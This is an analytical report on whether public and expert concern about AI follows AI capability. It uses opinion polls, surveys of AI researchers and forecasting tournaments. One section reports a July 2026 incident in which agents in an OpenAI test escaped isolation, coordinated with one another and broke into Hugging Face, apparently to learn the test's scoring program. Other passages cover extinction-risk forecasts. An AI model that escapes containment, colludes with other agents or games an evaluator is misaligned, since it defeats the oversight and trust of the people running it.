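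A Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), covers the same turning point in more detail. It surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023, using quotas and weights to make both samples resemble the Swiss adult population. Respondents judged whether it would be acceptable for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing a job candidate for interview, stopping a medical therapy and releasing a prisoner.

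Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share in favor of humans deciding without any advice from AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. The fall in average acceptance was statistically significant for four of the decisions according to the paper's summary chart, and for five according to its text. A human decision with AI assistance was the most popular option in both years, at 42% and then 41%.

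People are unlikely to have learned from using ChatGPT that AI was worse at deciding whom to release from prison. By the second survey, 45% had tried ChatGPT and only 4% had never heard of it, but using a chatbot provides almost no evidence of how well AI makes decisions about parole or insurance. People may have generalised from the mistakes they saw it make, or taken their view from the news. Baumann and colleagues counted articles from 187 news outlets and found that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled. Members of parliament also raised the subject more often. The researchers suspect that stories about errors and bias contributed to the fall in acceptance, but they did not test this and acknowledge that their study doesn't identify the cause.

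Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees but fell among those with less education. It fell significantly among women for five of the seven decisions, but among men only for the decision about loans. So the release of more capable systems did not affect everyone's views in the same way, though groups that differ in education may also differ in how they use AI, what they read and what they stand to lose.

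The study measured acceptance of ordinary automated decisions rather than fear of catastrophe. Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI that excluded systems smarter than people and called such systems unrealistic. The results therefore fit the rise in concern on Pew's question about daily life better than anything in YouGov's series on extinction.

### Access, saturation, delay and attention

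Perhaps people respond to the AI they can use rather than to the best AI available. That would explain why concern jumped when chatbots became widely available. It could also explain why concern did not rise in 2024, when the fastest progress came from "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Someone who used only those models would have seen AI improve less than half as fast.

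Americans seem to have noticed little of the progress. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who told Gallup that AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. These changes are small for a period in which the time horizon METR measures grew from minutes to hours, although its software tasks are weak evidence about driving. Their expectations are also modest. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% thought it would be in ten years. For translation, the figures were 47% now and 45% in ten years.

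If people haven't noticed a gain in capability, we can't conclude from the flat Pew series that they wouldn't worry if they did notice it. Their concern may depend on how capable they think AI is, even if it is almost unrelated to the ECI.

But growing access doesn't explain the later ups and downs very well. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's polls, and expectations of harm rose too. Yet the share who said AI affected their daily life at least to some extent was 53% in the first poll and 50% in the second. When Gallup's figure fell in 2024, one of its partners attributed the drop to growing familiarity. Anyone who argues that more use made people calmer in one year and more worried in another needs to specify what changed about the use.

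Concern may instead have reached its limit in 2023, once everyone inclined to worry was worried. This fits Pew's flat line, but Gallup's and YouGov's figures fell by nine or ten points and then mostly recovered, so they did not stay at a limit. Pew's question can also miss increases in concern. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times, as does someone whose concern and excitement have grown equally.

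Some of the figures fit better if concern follows capability after a delay. If news of progress takes about a year to spread, the large gains between mid-2024 and mid-2025 should have raised concern by 2026, and Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures did rise. But with the same delay, GPT-4's release in March 2023 should have raised concern in 2024, when Gallup's figure fell. We could assume a longer or shorter delay, but with so few surveys, some delay will fit almost any series.

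The remaining possibility is that concern follows attention. YouGov's first poll took place within two weeks of the open letter that called for a pause in AI development, when the subject was prominent in the news. Concern about extinction then declined for a year and a half, as we would expect if people were forgetting the letter. On this explanation, a similar burst of attention would have to account for the recovery in 2025. The accidents of summer 2026 can't account for it, because they came after every figure in the table except Quinnipiac's from September. Attention also depends partly on capability, since ChatGPT was in the news partly because of what it could do. If better models cause coverage and coverage causes concern, then concern still follows capability, but indirectly.

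Saturation is the weakest of these explanations because two of the series directly contradict it. Access and attention both fit the 2023 jump, and the data can't distinguish between them.

### What a proper test would need

Pew has asked its current question five times, which gives four changes to explain. A formula with four adjustable weights can match any four changes perfectly, whatever the weights represent. A perfect fit using capability, access, news coverage and party leaders would therefore not show whether any of them affected concern.

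A second difficulty is that measured AI capability rises by about the same amount every year, so its effect on concern is hard to separate from the effects of time and of everything else that has grown since 2023, such as the number of users or the sums invested. Periods when progress speeds up, slows down or surprises people are more informative. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, but according to Epoch AI no model since has led for much more than three months. The lead therefore changes several times between annual surveys, and researchers can't use them to link a change in concern to any one new leader.

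Researchers on climate opinion have already dealt with a similar problem. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017), Carmichael and Brulle combined 74 American surveys into a single quarterly measure of concern about climate change. They tracked how the answers to each question changed over time and extracted the movement the questions shared, so they never had to compare the level of concern on one question with the level on another. They then tested five possible influences while accounting for the economy: extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, cues from political elites, and campaigning by advocates and their opponents.

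Carmichael and Brulle used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked equations together, because one influence can work through another. They found that media coverage had an important effect on concern, but that coverage itself depended largely on elite cues and the economy. An analysis of only coverage and concern would have attributed to the media effects that began elsewhere. Elite cues, advocacy, weather and the economy all influenced concern, while efforts to inform the public about climate science had no detectable effect.

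An equivalent model for AI would use a capability index in place of the climate model's weather data. It would also need regular measures of expert forecasts, the number of people who use AI, news coverage, statements by party leaders and campaigning. Linked equations could then estimate each link of the long route (b, c and d) separately. Concerns about jobs, everyday harm and extinction would need separate series, since these concerns have not moved together.

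It would also help to run the analysis separately for different groups, because an influence that calms one group and alarms another can cancel out in the national average. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) applied this approach to the gap between Republicans and Democrats on climate change. For AI, an obvious place to start is with younger and older adults, whose answers diverge in Gallup's polls.

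Even the climate results are uncertain. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, an earlier analysis by Brulle and colleagues covering 2002 to 2010, found that extreme weather had no effect on concern. A later analysis with a few more years of data and a revised model did find an effect. Carmichael and Brulle had 52 quarterly observations and still warned that this was too few for firm conclusions about cause and effect. A quarterly series on AI that began in January 2027 would not reach 52 observations until the end of 2039. Monthly polls would reach that number in a little over four years, and could also show how concern changes in the weeks before and after a major release.

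## What people learn from use, work and accidents

A national average can't show whether people became worried because of something they saw or something they heard. Comparing groups with different experiences of AI helps a little. Some Americans use AI every day, others have never tried it, and some are looking for a first job in fields where employers may be giving junior work to software. If people react strongly to what they see for themselves, these groups' worries should differ.

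### How capable people think AI is

People have to notice progress before they can react to it. Gallup found the most change on tasks where the share of people who think AI does worse than humans fell by five to seven points. On those tasks, more people than before said AI does about as well as a person. Views on hiring recommendations barely changed, and help with homework was the only task on which more people than before said AI does better than humans (29%, up from 26%).

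A YouGov result seems to point the other way, with twice as many Americans now considering computers smarter than people as in 2022. But the increase may be only about ten points. In February and March 2026, 19% told YouGov that some technology had already become more intelligent than humans, and if the share that doubled is now about that size, it grew by roughly ten points. That would be a somewhat larger shift than Gallup's, but a vaguer one, since "more intelligent" can mean anything from quicker arithmetic to better judgement.

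People also use comparisons between AI and humans to express what they think of each other. In July 2026, 33% told YouGov that AI thinks better than the average person and 29% that it thinks worse, a lead of 4 points for AI. When AI was compared with Democrats its lead was 13 points, and with Republicans 15, although most Americans belong to or lean toward one of those parties. Fifty-two percent said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Any rise in AI's ratings could therefore come partly from a falling opinion of people. Answers about particular skills seem more informative. AI led humans by 26 points on factual questions and by 5 on complex reasoning, but trailed them by 12 on creativity.

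Public expectations about software, the main subject of METR's tests, hardly changed while AI was quickly getting better at it. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a poll from March of that year, found that 44% expected AI to be better than trained professionals at creating software within a decade. YouGov found 44% again in August 2025, and an earlier YouGov poll had found 43%. People who had expected this progress had no reason to change their forecast, but the majority who didn't expect AI to overtake programmers should have been surprised by it, and some of them should have changed their answer.

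Many people have so far only heard about the changes AI is expected to bring. In a poll taken around 1 March 2026 and reported in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 53% of voters said AI was not very or not at all useful in their daily lives. The same proportion expected it to change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. Since most voters find AI of little use, much of the ten-point rise probably comes from what they have read or been told.

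Even people who accept that AI is capable may not trust it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how people would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 81% wanted both the AI and a human, and 14% wanted only a human. Wanting both makes sense if they make different mistakes, but the 14% would knowingly accept a less accurate reading.

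### Users are more hopeful, but not about jobs

About half of American adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Regular users think better of AI than other people do. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 39% of regular users expected mostly or entirely positive effects on society and 26% expected negative ones. The figures were 14% and 51% among people who had used AI but not regularly, and 4% and 62% among those who had watched others use it but never tried it.

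The pattern does not hold when the questions are more specific. *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) compared people who had not used AI in the past month with light users and heavy users (those who had used it many times or almost every day). The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
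|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users should have the best idea of what AI can do, and in YouGov's July poll they rated its reasoning higher than other people did. Yet fear for jobs was almost identical across the three groups, which were divided by how much they use AI. If seeing AI's abilities up close made people more or less afraid, heavy users would differ from non-users. Two opposite effects could be cancelling out, but a simpler explanation is that people who use a chatbot find out whether it helps with an essay or a spreadsheet, while even the heaviest users have to learn from someone else what employers will do with it or where the data goes.

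Use doesn't seem to teach people much about the technology either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They got 48% right on average and daily users got 49%, where random guessing would be expected to get 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Daily users were also about as likely to be worried about AI as adults overall (48%, against half).

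People who have worked in technology are about as worried about human extinction as Americans in general. In YouGov's poll of February and March, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of Americans overall. Most of those workers have presumably never built an AI model, so this is only weak evidence about the people who have.

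None of these comparisons shows that using AI makes people more hopeful, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. Between Annenberg's February–March and June–July surveys, the share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of those non-users who expected a negative impact on the country rose from 46% to 54%. That would happen if people who had come to dislike AI were giving it up. But the surveys included only 195 and 253 non-users, so the eight-point rise could easily be due to chance.

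Age, politics and occupation may also lead people both to use AI and to like it, and could produce much of the gap in opinion between users and non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind. According to YouGov, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect good effects from it. Fox News found that men under 45 were among the most likely to call it useful.

Changes over time differ from comparisons between people. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of adults who had ever used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. The share who said they were angry about AI also rose, from 19% to 30%. If using AI calms people, the effect was too small to prevent this rise in anger. Some of the new users may also have had little choice. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, and people who start because they have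 to may not come to like it as much as enthusiasts do.

Because those reluctant users did not choose AI, any change in their views after they started using it would be better evidence of the effect of using it than a comparison between people who chose to use AI and people who chose not to. Better still, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a subscription and some training, then ask everyone the same questions a few months later.

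People seem to separate their own experience from their view of the country. In October's ABC poll, most respondents called AI bad for society, but only 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH. In the September poll by CBS News and YouGov, more workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

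### Young adults and their first jobs

If direct experience drives concern, the effect should show among young adults. They use AI more than older people (in YouGov's March poll, 73% of under-30s had tried it, compared with 52% of people aged 65 and over), and many of them are entering a job market that AI may be changing. Their concern has risen. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down Pew's long-running question by age. The table gives the share of each group who felt more concerned than excited.

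| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Every age group became more concerned in 2023. After that, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. These changes largely offset each other, which helps explain why Pew's national figure looks flat.

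Young people's expectations about jobs also changed. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share who thought it would create more fell from 14% to 5%. McClain and Park report a similar rise over two years, from 61% to 73%.

Younger people have been catching up with their elders in expecting job losses, but they are still less likely to expect them. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), reporting a May 2026 poll, found them somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses, perhaps because they knew AI better. This is consistent with the Gallup and Pew findings, which describe a change in views, while CBS describes their level. Even after the 13-point jump, Gallup's under-30s were below the national figure of 79%.

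All this would count as direct tracking if AI had made it harder to find a first job and young people could tell. McClain and Park note that experts disagree about the first condition. Many warn that AI threatens jobs, while others argue that it creates them. The second condition is also doubtful. A graduate who sends out a hundred applications and hears nothing back knows that hiring is slow, but can't see whether employers are using AI instead of trainees, expecting a recession, or regretting that they hired too many people a few years ago. An applicant who blames AI has probably taken the explanation from the news or from friends.

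Americans also feared job losses from AI before any general rise in unemployment. In August 2025, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. The unemployment rate was then only 4.2%. A low national rate could hide trouble among new graduates, but it is unlikely to explain such widespread worry.

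Two of Annenberg's results make it harder to explain young people's pessimism by their own prospects. In its February and March survey, 29% of adults under 30 worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. The question would miss someone who fears never being hired, but only 13% of the under-30s said they weren't working.

In June and July, 69% of under-30s expected AI to harm employment, 19 points more than among people aged 65 and over. The gap was wider for the environment, at 32 points (67% against 35%). Young people can't have learned about AI's effect on the environment by using a chatbot or applying for jobs. Their greater pessimism about it may come from what they read and whom they trust, which may also explain part of their pessimism about work.

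In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older ones to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to believe that it would bring economic gains for everyone.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times. METR investigated the break-in and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

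An accident like this is evidence about capability, because a weaker system could not have got out, but it also reflects how well the company had secured its test. Hardly anyone saw it happen, so it could affect public concern only through news reports. Still, there would have been nothing to report if the agents had not got out, so the story was more than a rumour.

Much of the worry that the break-in might have caused already existed. In a Fox News poll in early March, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. In October, after the break-in, 64% gave that answer in the Associated Press-NORC poll, Boston 25 News reports. YouGov and AP-NORC recruit people differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, but it gives no sign of a surge.

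Pollsters who repeated their own questions also found little change. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life showed no rise between March and September. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI had a negative impact rose three points between August and September, but that could be due to chance.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, reported a clearer change. It found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. All three groups could react to the same accident, so the gap between them must come from something else, such as whom they believe or what they already thought.

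The August Reuters/Ipsos poll is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the break-in, because many respondents may already have heard about it. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The September poll certainly came after a new warning from inside the industry. Early that month, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Major AI companies were calling for a slowdown at about the same time.

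Even if the three-point rise was real, two polls are not enough to identify its cause. It could be the delayed effect of the break-in, the effect of the resignation, or the sum of a five-point rise from the warnings and a two-point fall for some unrelated reason. New AI models and the election campaign are also possible causes. More frequent polls would only partly solve the problem, because the events may have caused one another. If executives called for a slowdown partly because of the break-in, then any alarm their words caused was also indirectly an effect of the break-in.

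Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion about the agents. In that survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. Annenberg had questioned 1,241 of the same people a few months earlier, so a third round of interviews could show which of them changed their minds after the summer, and whether those who had followed the break-in changed their views more than those who had heard only the warnings. To isolate the effect of the news itself, researchers could ask a random half of a sample to read an account of the break-in before answering.

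### Data centres

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, are the one part of the industry that people can see, and sometimes hear, from their own street. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% of respondents opposed building one in their community. The main reasons they gave were electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*).

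These are direct observations, or at least local ones, but they contain almost no information about what AI can do. A data centre makes as much noise and draws as much power whether the model it runs is capable or useless. The scale of construction does show how much companies expect to earn. Birnbaum puts four technology companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $650 billion. But investors have put large sums into disappointing technologies before, and neighbours who object to the noise aren't judging whether the investment is sound.

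Opposition to data centres can also grow without any change in what people think of AI itself. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. A different mix of respondents doesn't explain the rise either, because opposition grew by about as much (12.5 points) among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Opposition to data centres rose by similar amounts among heavy users of AI (from 48% to 60%) and non-users (from 53% to 64%).

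Opinions about data centres also seem less settled than opinions about AI. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.55 for data centres and 0.64 for AI's impact on the country, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Polls differ on which age group is more opposed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of under-30s opposed a local data centre, compared with 57% of people aged 65 and over. But YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that young adults were less opposed than older ones.

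A pollster who used opposition to data centres to measure concern about AI would therefore have recorded a 12-point rise in four months, while Annenberg found no rise in concern when it asked about AI's impact on the country.

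## Whether expert forecasts follow capability

Most people can't judge AI's progress from their own experience, so they have to rely on experts, who can only help if their views change when the technology does. Experts forecast both when AI will reach some level, such as doing every job better than people, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)". An expert can change one forecast and keep the other, for example by moving the date for human-level AI from 2060 to 2040 while still considering it harmless.

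### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". Each respondent gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

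AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the survey's main results, based on 1,580 respondents. The table also shows the share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. For the first two surveys, that share comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

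| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | Probability of extinction or similar: median | Probability of extinction or similar: mean | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% | 70% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% | 72% |

The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. AI had improved between 2016 and 2022 too, so researchers either expected that progress or were slow to react to it. Still, their largest revision followed the most surprising advance, as we would expect under mediated tracking.

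The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, which depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who named the year for a given probability put even odds of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away. Another group, asked when machines could do every occupation, put even odds in 2116, 69 years later than for every task, although occupations consist of tasks. Analysts also make several judgement calls when they fit curves to the answers and combine them, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* But these problems affected every survey, and even the 34 years in 2023 was less than the 37 years the 2022 survey had found with both kinds of question combined.

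Researchers' estimates of danger did not clearly rise between 2022 and 2023, even though their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. The median probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the question in the table, stayed at 5%. The mean rose by half a point, which could easily be chance because only 149 people had answered the question in 2022. On a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

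The median then doubled to 10% in 2024, but this probably overstates the change, since the mean rose by only two points. People tend to give round numbers, and AI Impacts had noted in 2022 that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a few more worried respondents could have moved it from one to the other.

Support for safety research grew by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date for powerful AI hardly moved, and by one point when that date moved 13 years. A belief that powerful AI would arrive sooner therefore doesn't explain why researchers became more cautious in those six years.

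About 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and they may not be typical. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the extinction figures are too high. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. If such biases stay the same from survey to survey, they would distort the measured level of concern more than the trend.

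By contrast, when a survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation first, just as voters can expect extinction and still rank housing above it.

### How specific forecasts turned out

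Forecasts of AI test results can be checked much sooner than forecasts for 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which participants predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

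On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already passed the public's forecast for December and made more than four fifths of the gain that experts expected. METR estimates that task length has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts' forecast matched this long-run trend, but actual progress was faster.

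An earlier tournament produced larger errors in the same direction. In 2022, researchers from the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict AI test results, among other things. A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress, according to You On AI's online reference page *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of only 9.7%. Several tests can exceed expectations for the same reason, so there were fewer separate mistakes than it seems, but the forecasts were still much too cautious.

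AI Impacts' respondents also slightly revised their forecasts for specific tasks. Of 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved 21 earlier and 11 later, by an average of one year overall. This can be consistent with the 13-year change for high-level machine intelligence, because a change in the expected speed of progress moves distant dates more. If progress goes twice as fast as expected, a task four years away comes two years sooner, and one 36 years away comes 18 years sooner.

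Forecasters who expect very fast progress have had to revise their dates both later and earlier. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. The group later moved its estimates later. Its November 2026 update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". We should expect repeated revision both from people who respond to new evidence and from people who follow the mood of the moment, so the revisions count in the group's favour only if they came after informative test results.

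The institute's panel provides better evidence because many of the same people answered twice. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, about a third as much as the experts'. Experts' views of AI therefore moved with its progress, but the public's had changed little by the second survey.

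The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence is later than many others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Under the strict definition used, a commercial system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Participants were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which isn't quite the same as when it would exist. Readers easily miss this distinction, and an update in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the institute had to correct a report that presented a similar forecast of panelists' votes as a plain probability.

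Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists. The poll defined it more loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person.

Comparing different surveys can also hide a change. Experts answering AI Impacts' repeated question brought their date forward by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, to 2042. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), whose results first appeared in 2014, found even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Because 2042 falls in that range, comparing only these two results would suggest that expert forecasts had not changed in a decade.

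### Two groups who could not persuade each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could settle the disagreement about the danger from AI. It recruited 11 experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The groups studied each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

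The median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was therefore 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The final figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, which later became a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

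Matthews, who covered the project for Vox, concluded that a lack of information or contact with other views could not explain the gap, because the participants had received plenty of both. Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of Vox's coverage, attributes the gap to different expectations for the distant future and to a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. A sceptic can argue that new technologies have never wiped out humanity, so predicting that AI will do so requires very strong evidence. A worried expert can reply that the burden falls on those who call AI safe, because nobody has ever built something more intelligent than people.

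Experts who start this far apart can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose an incident is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. A worried expert who started at a 20% chance of catastrophe should move to 33%, and a sceptic who started at 0.12% should move to 0.24%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, but the sceptic would need about eight such independent incidents to reach even 20%.

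Timelines can be checked more often than forecasts of catastrophe. Each new model shows whether progress is ahead of a timeline or behind it, but a year without a catastrophe is little evidence for either the worried experts or the sceptics. If a 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2023, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in any one year would be about 99.7%. A sceptic would put it at nearly 100%, so another safe year gives a worried expert almost no reason to reconsider.

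This was a small project, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how stubborn AI experts are in general. But the wider field has similar divisions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun and Hinton both pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, so ignorance of the technology can't explain their disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a November 2026 survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, while others called it low or declined to estimate it.

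### Do the unworried know the arguments?

Some experts may be unworried because they have never studied the case for worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the experts in Field's survey formed two camps, one viewing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't.

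Learning the arguments may make experts worry, or experts who already worry may be more likely to learn them. Grace and colleagues similarly found higher estimates among researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and the cause could again run in either direction. The institute's project counts against the idea that unfamiliarity is the main reason some experts worry less, since the sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and their estimates moved by 0.02 percentage points. But the sceptics had probably met many of the arguments before, so they weren't typical of Field's unfamiliar experts.

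People certainly select themselves by how worried they are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% before anyone had spoken. That is ten times the median among AI researchers on a similar question in 2023, so a poll of the audience would mainly have reflected who comes to such events.

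Capability still matters to most experts' estimates of danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel judged the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. If those were the only two possibilities, an expert's overall estimate would be:

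P(catastrophe) = 10% × P(rapid progress) + 2% × P(slow progress)

If an expert's probability of rapid progress rose from 20% to 40%, their estimate of the danger would rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. This substantial change in belief about capability adds less than two points, whereas the sceptics and the worried group were about 20 points apart in 2023. Experts' disagreement therefore depends far more on what they believe a powerful AI would do than on when they expect it.

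### Experts and the public

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. In Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found experts less optimistic than Pew did, but still more optimistic than the public, with 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public holding favourable long-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures in spring 2026 were 57.5% for experts and 42% for the public.

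Forecasts from the institute's panel suggest that the public expects less powerful and less dangerous AI than experts do, even though it is gloomier. Members of the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time only by 2037, seven years later than experts. They gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62%. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio.

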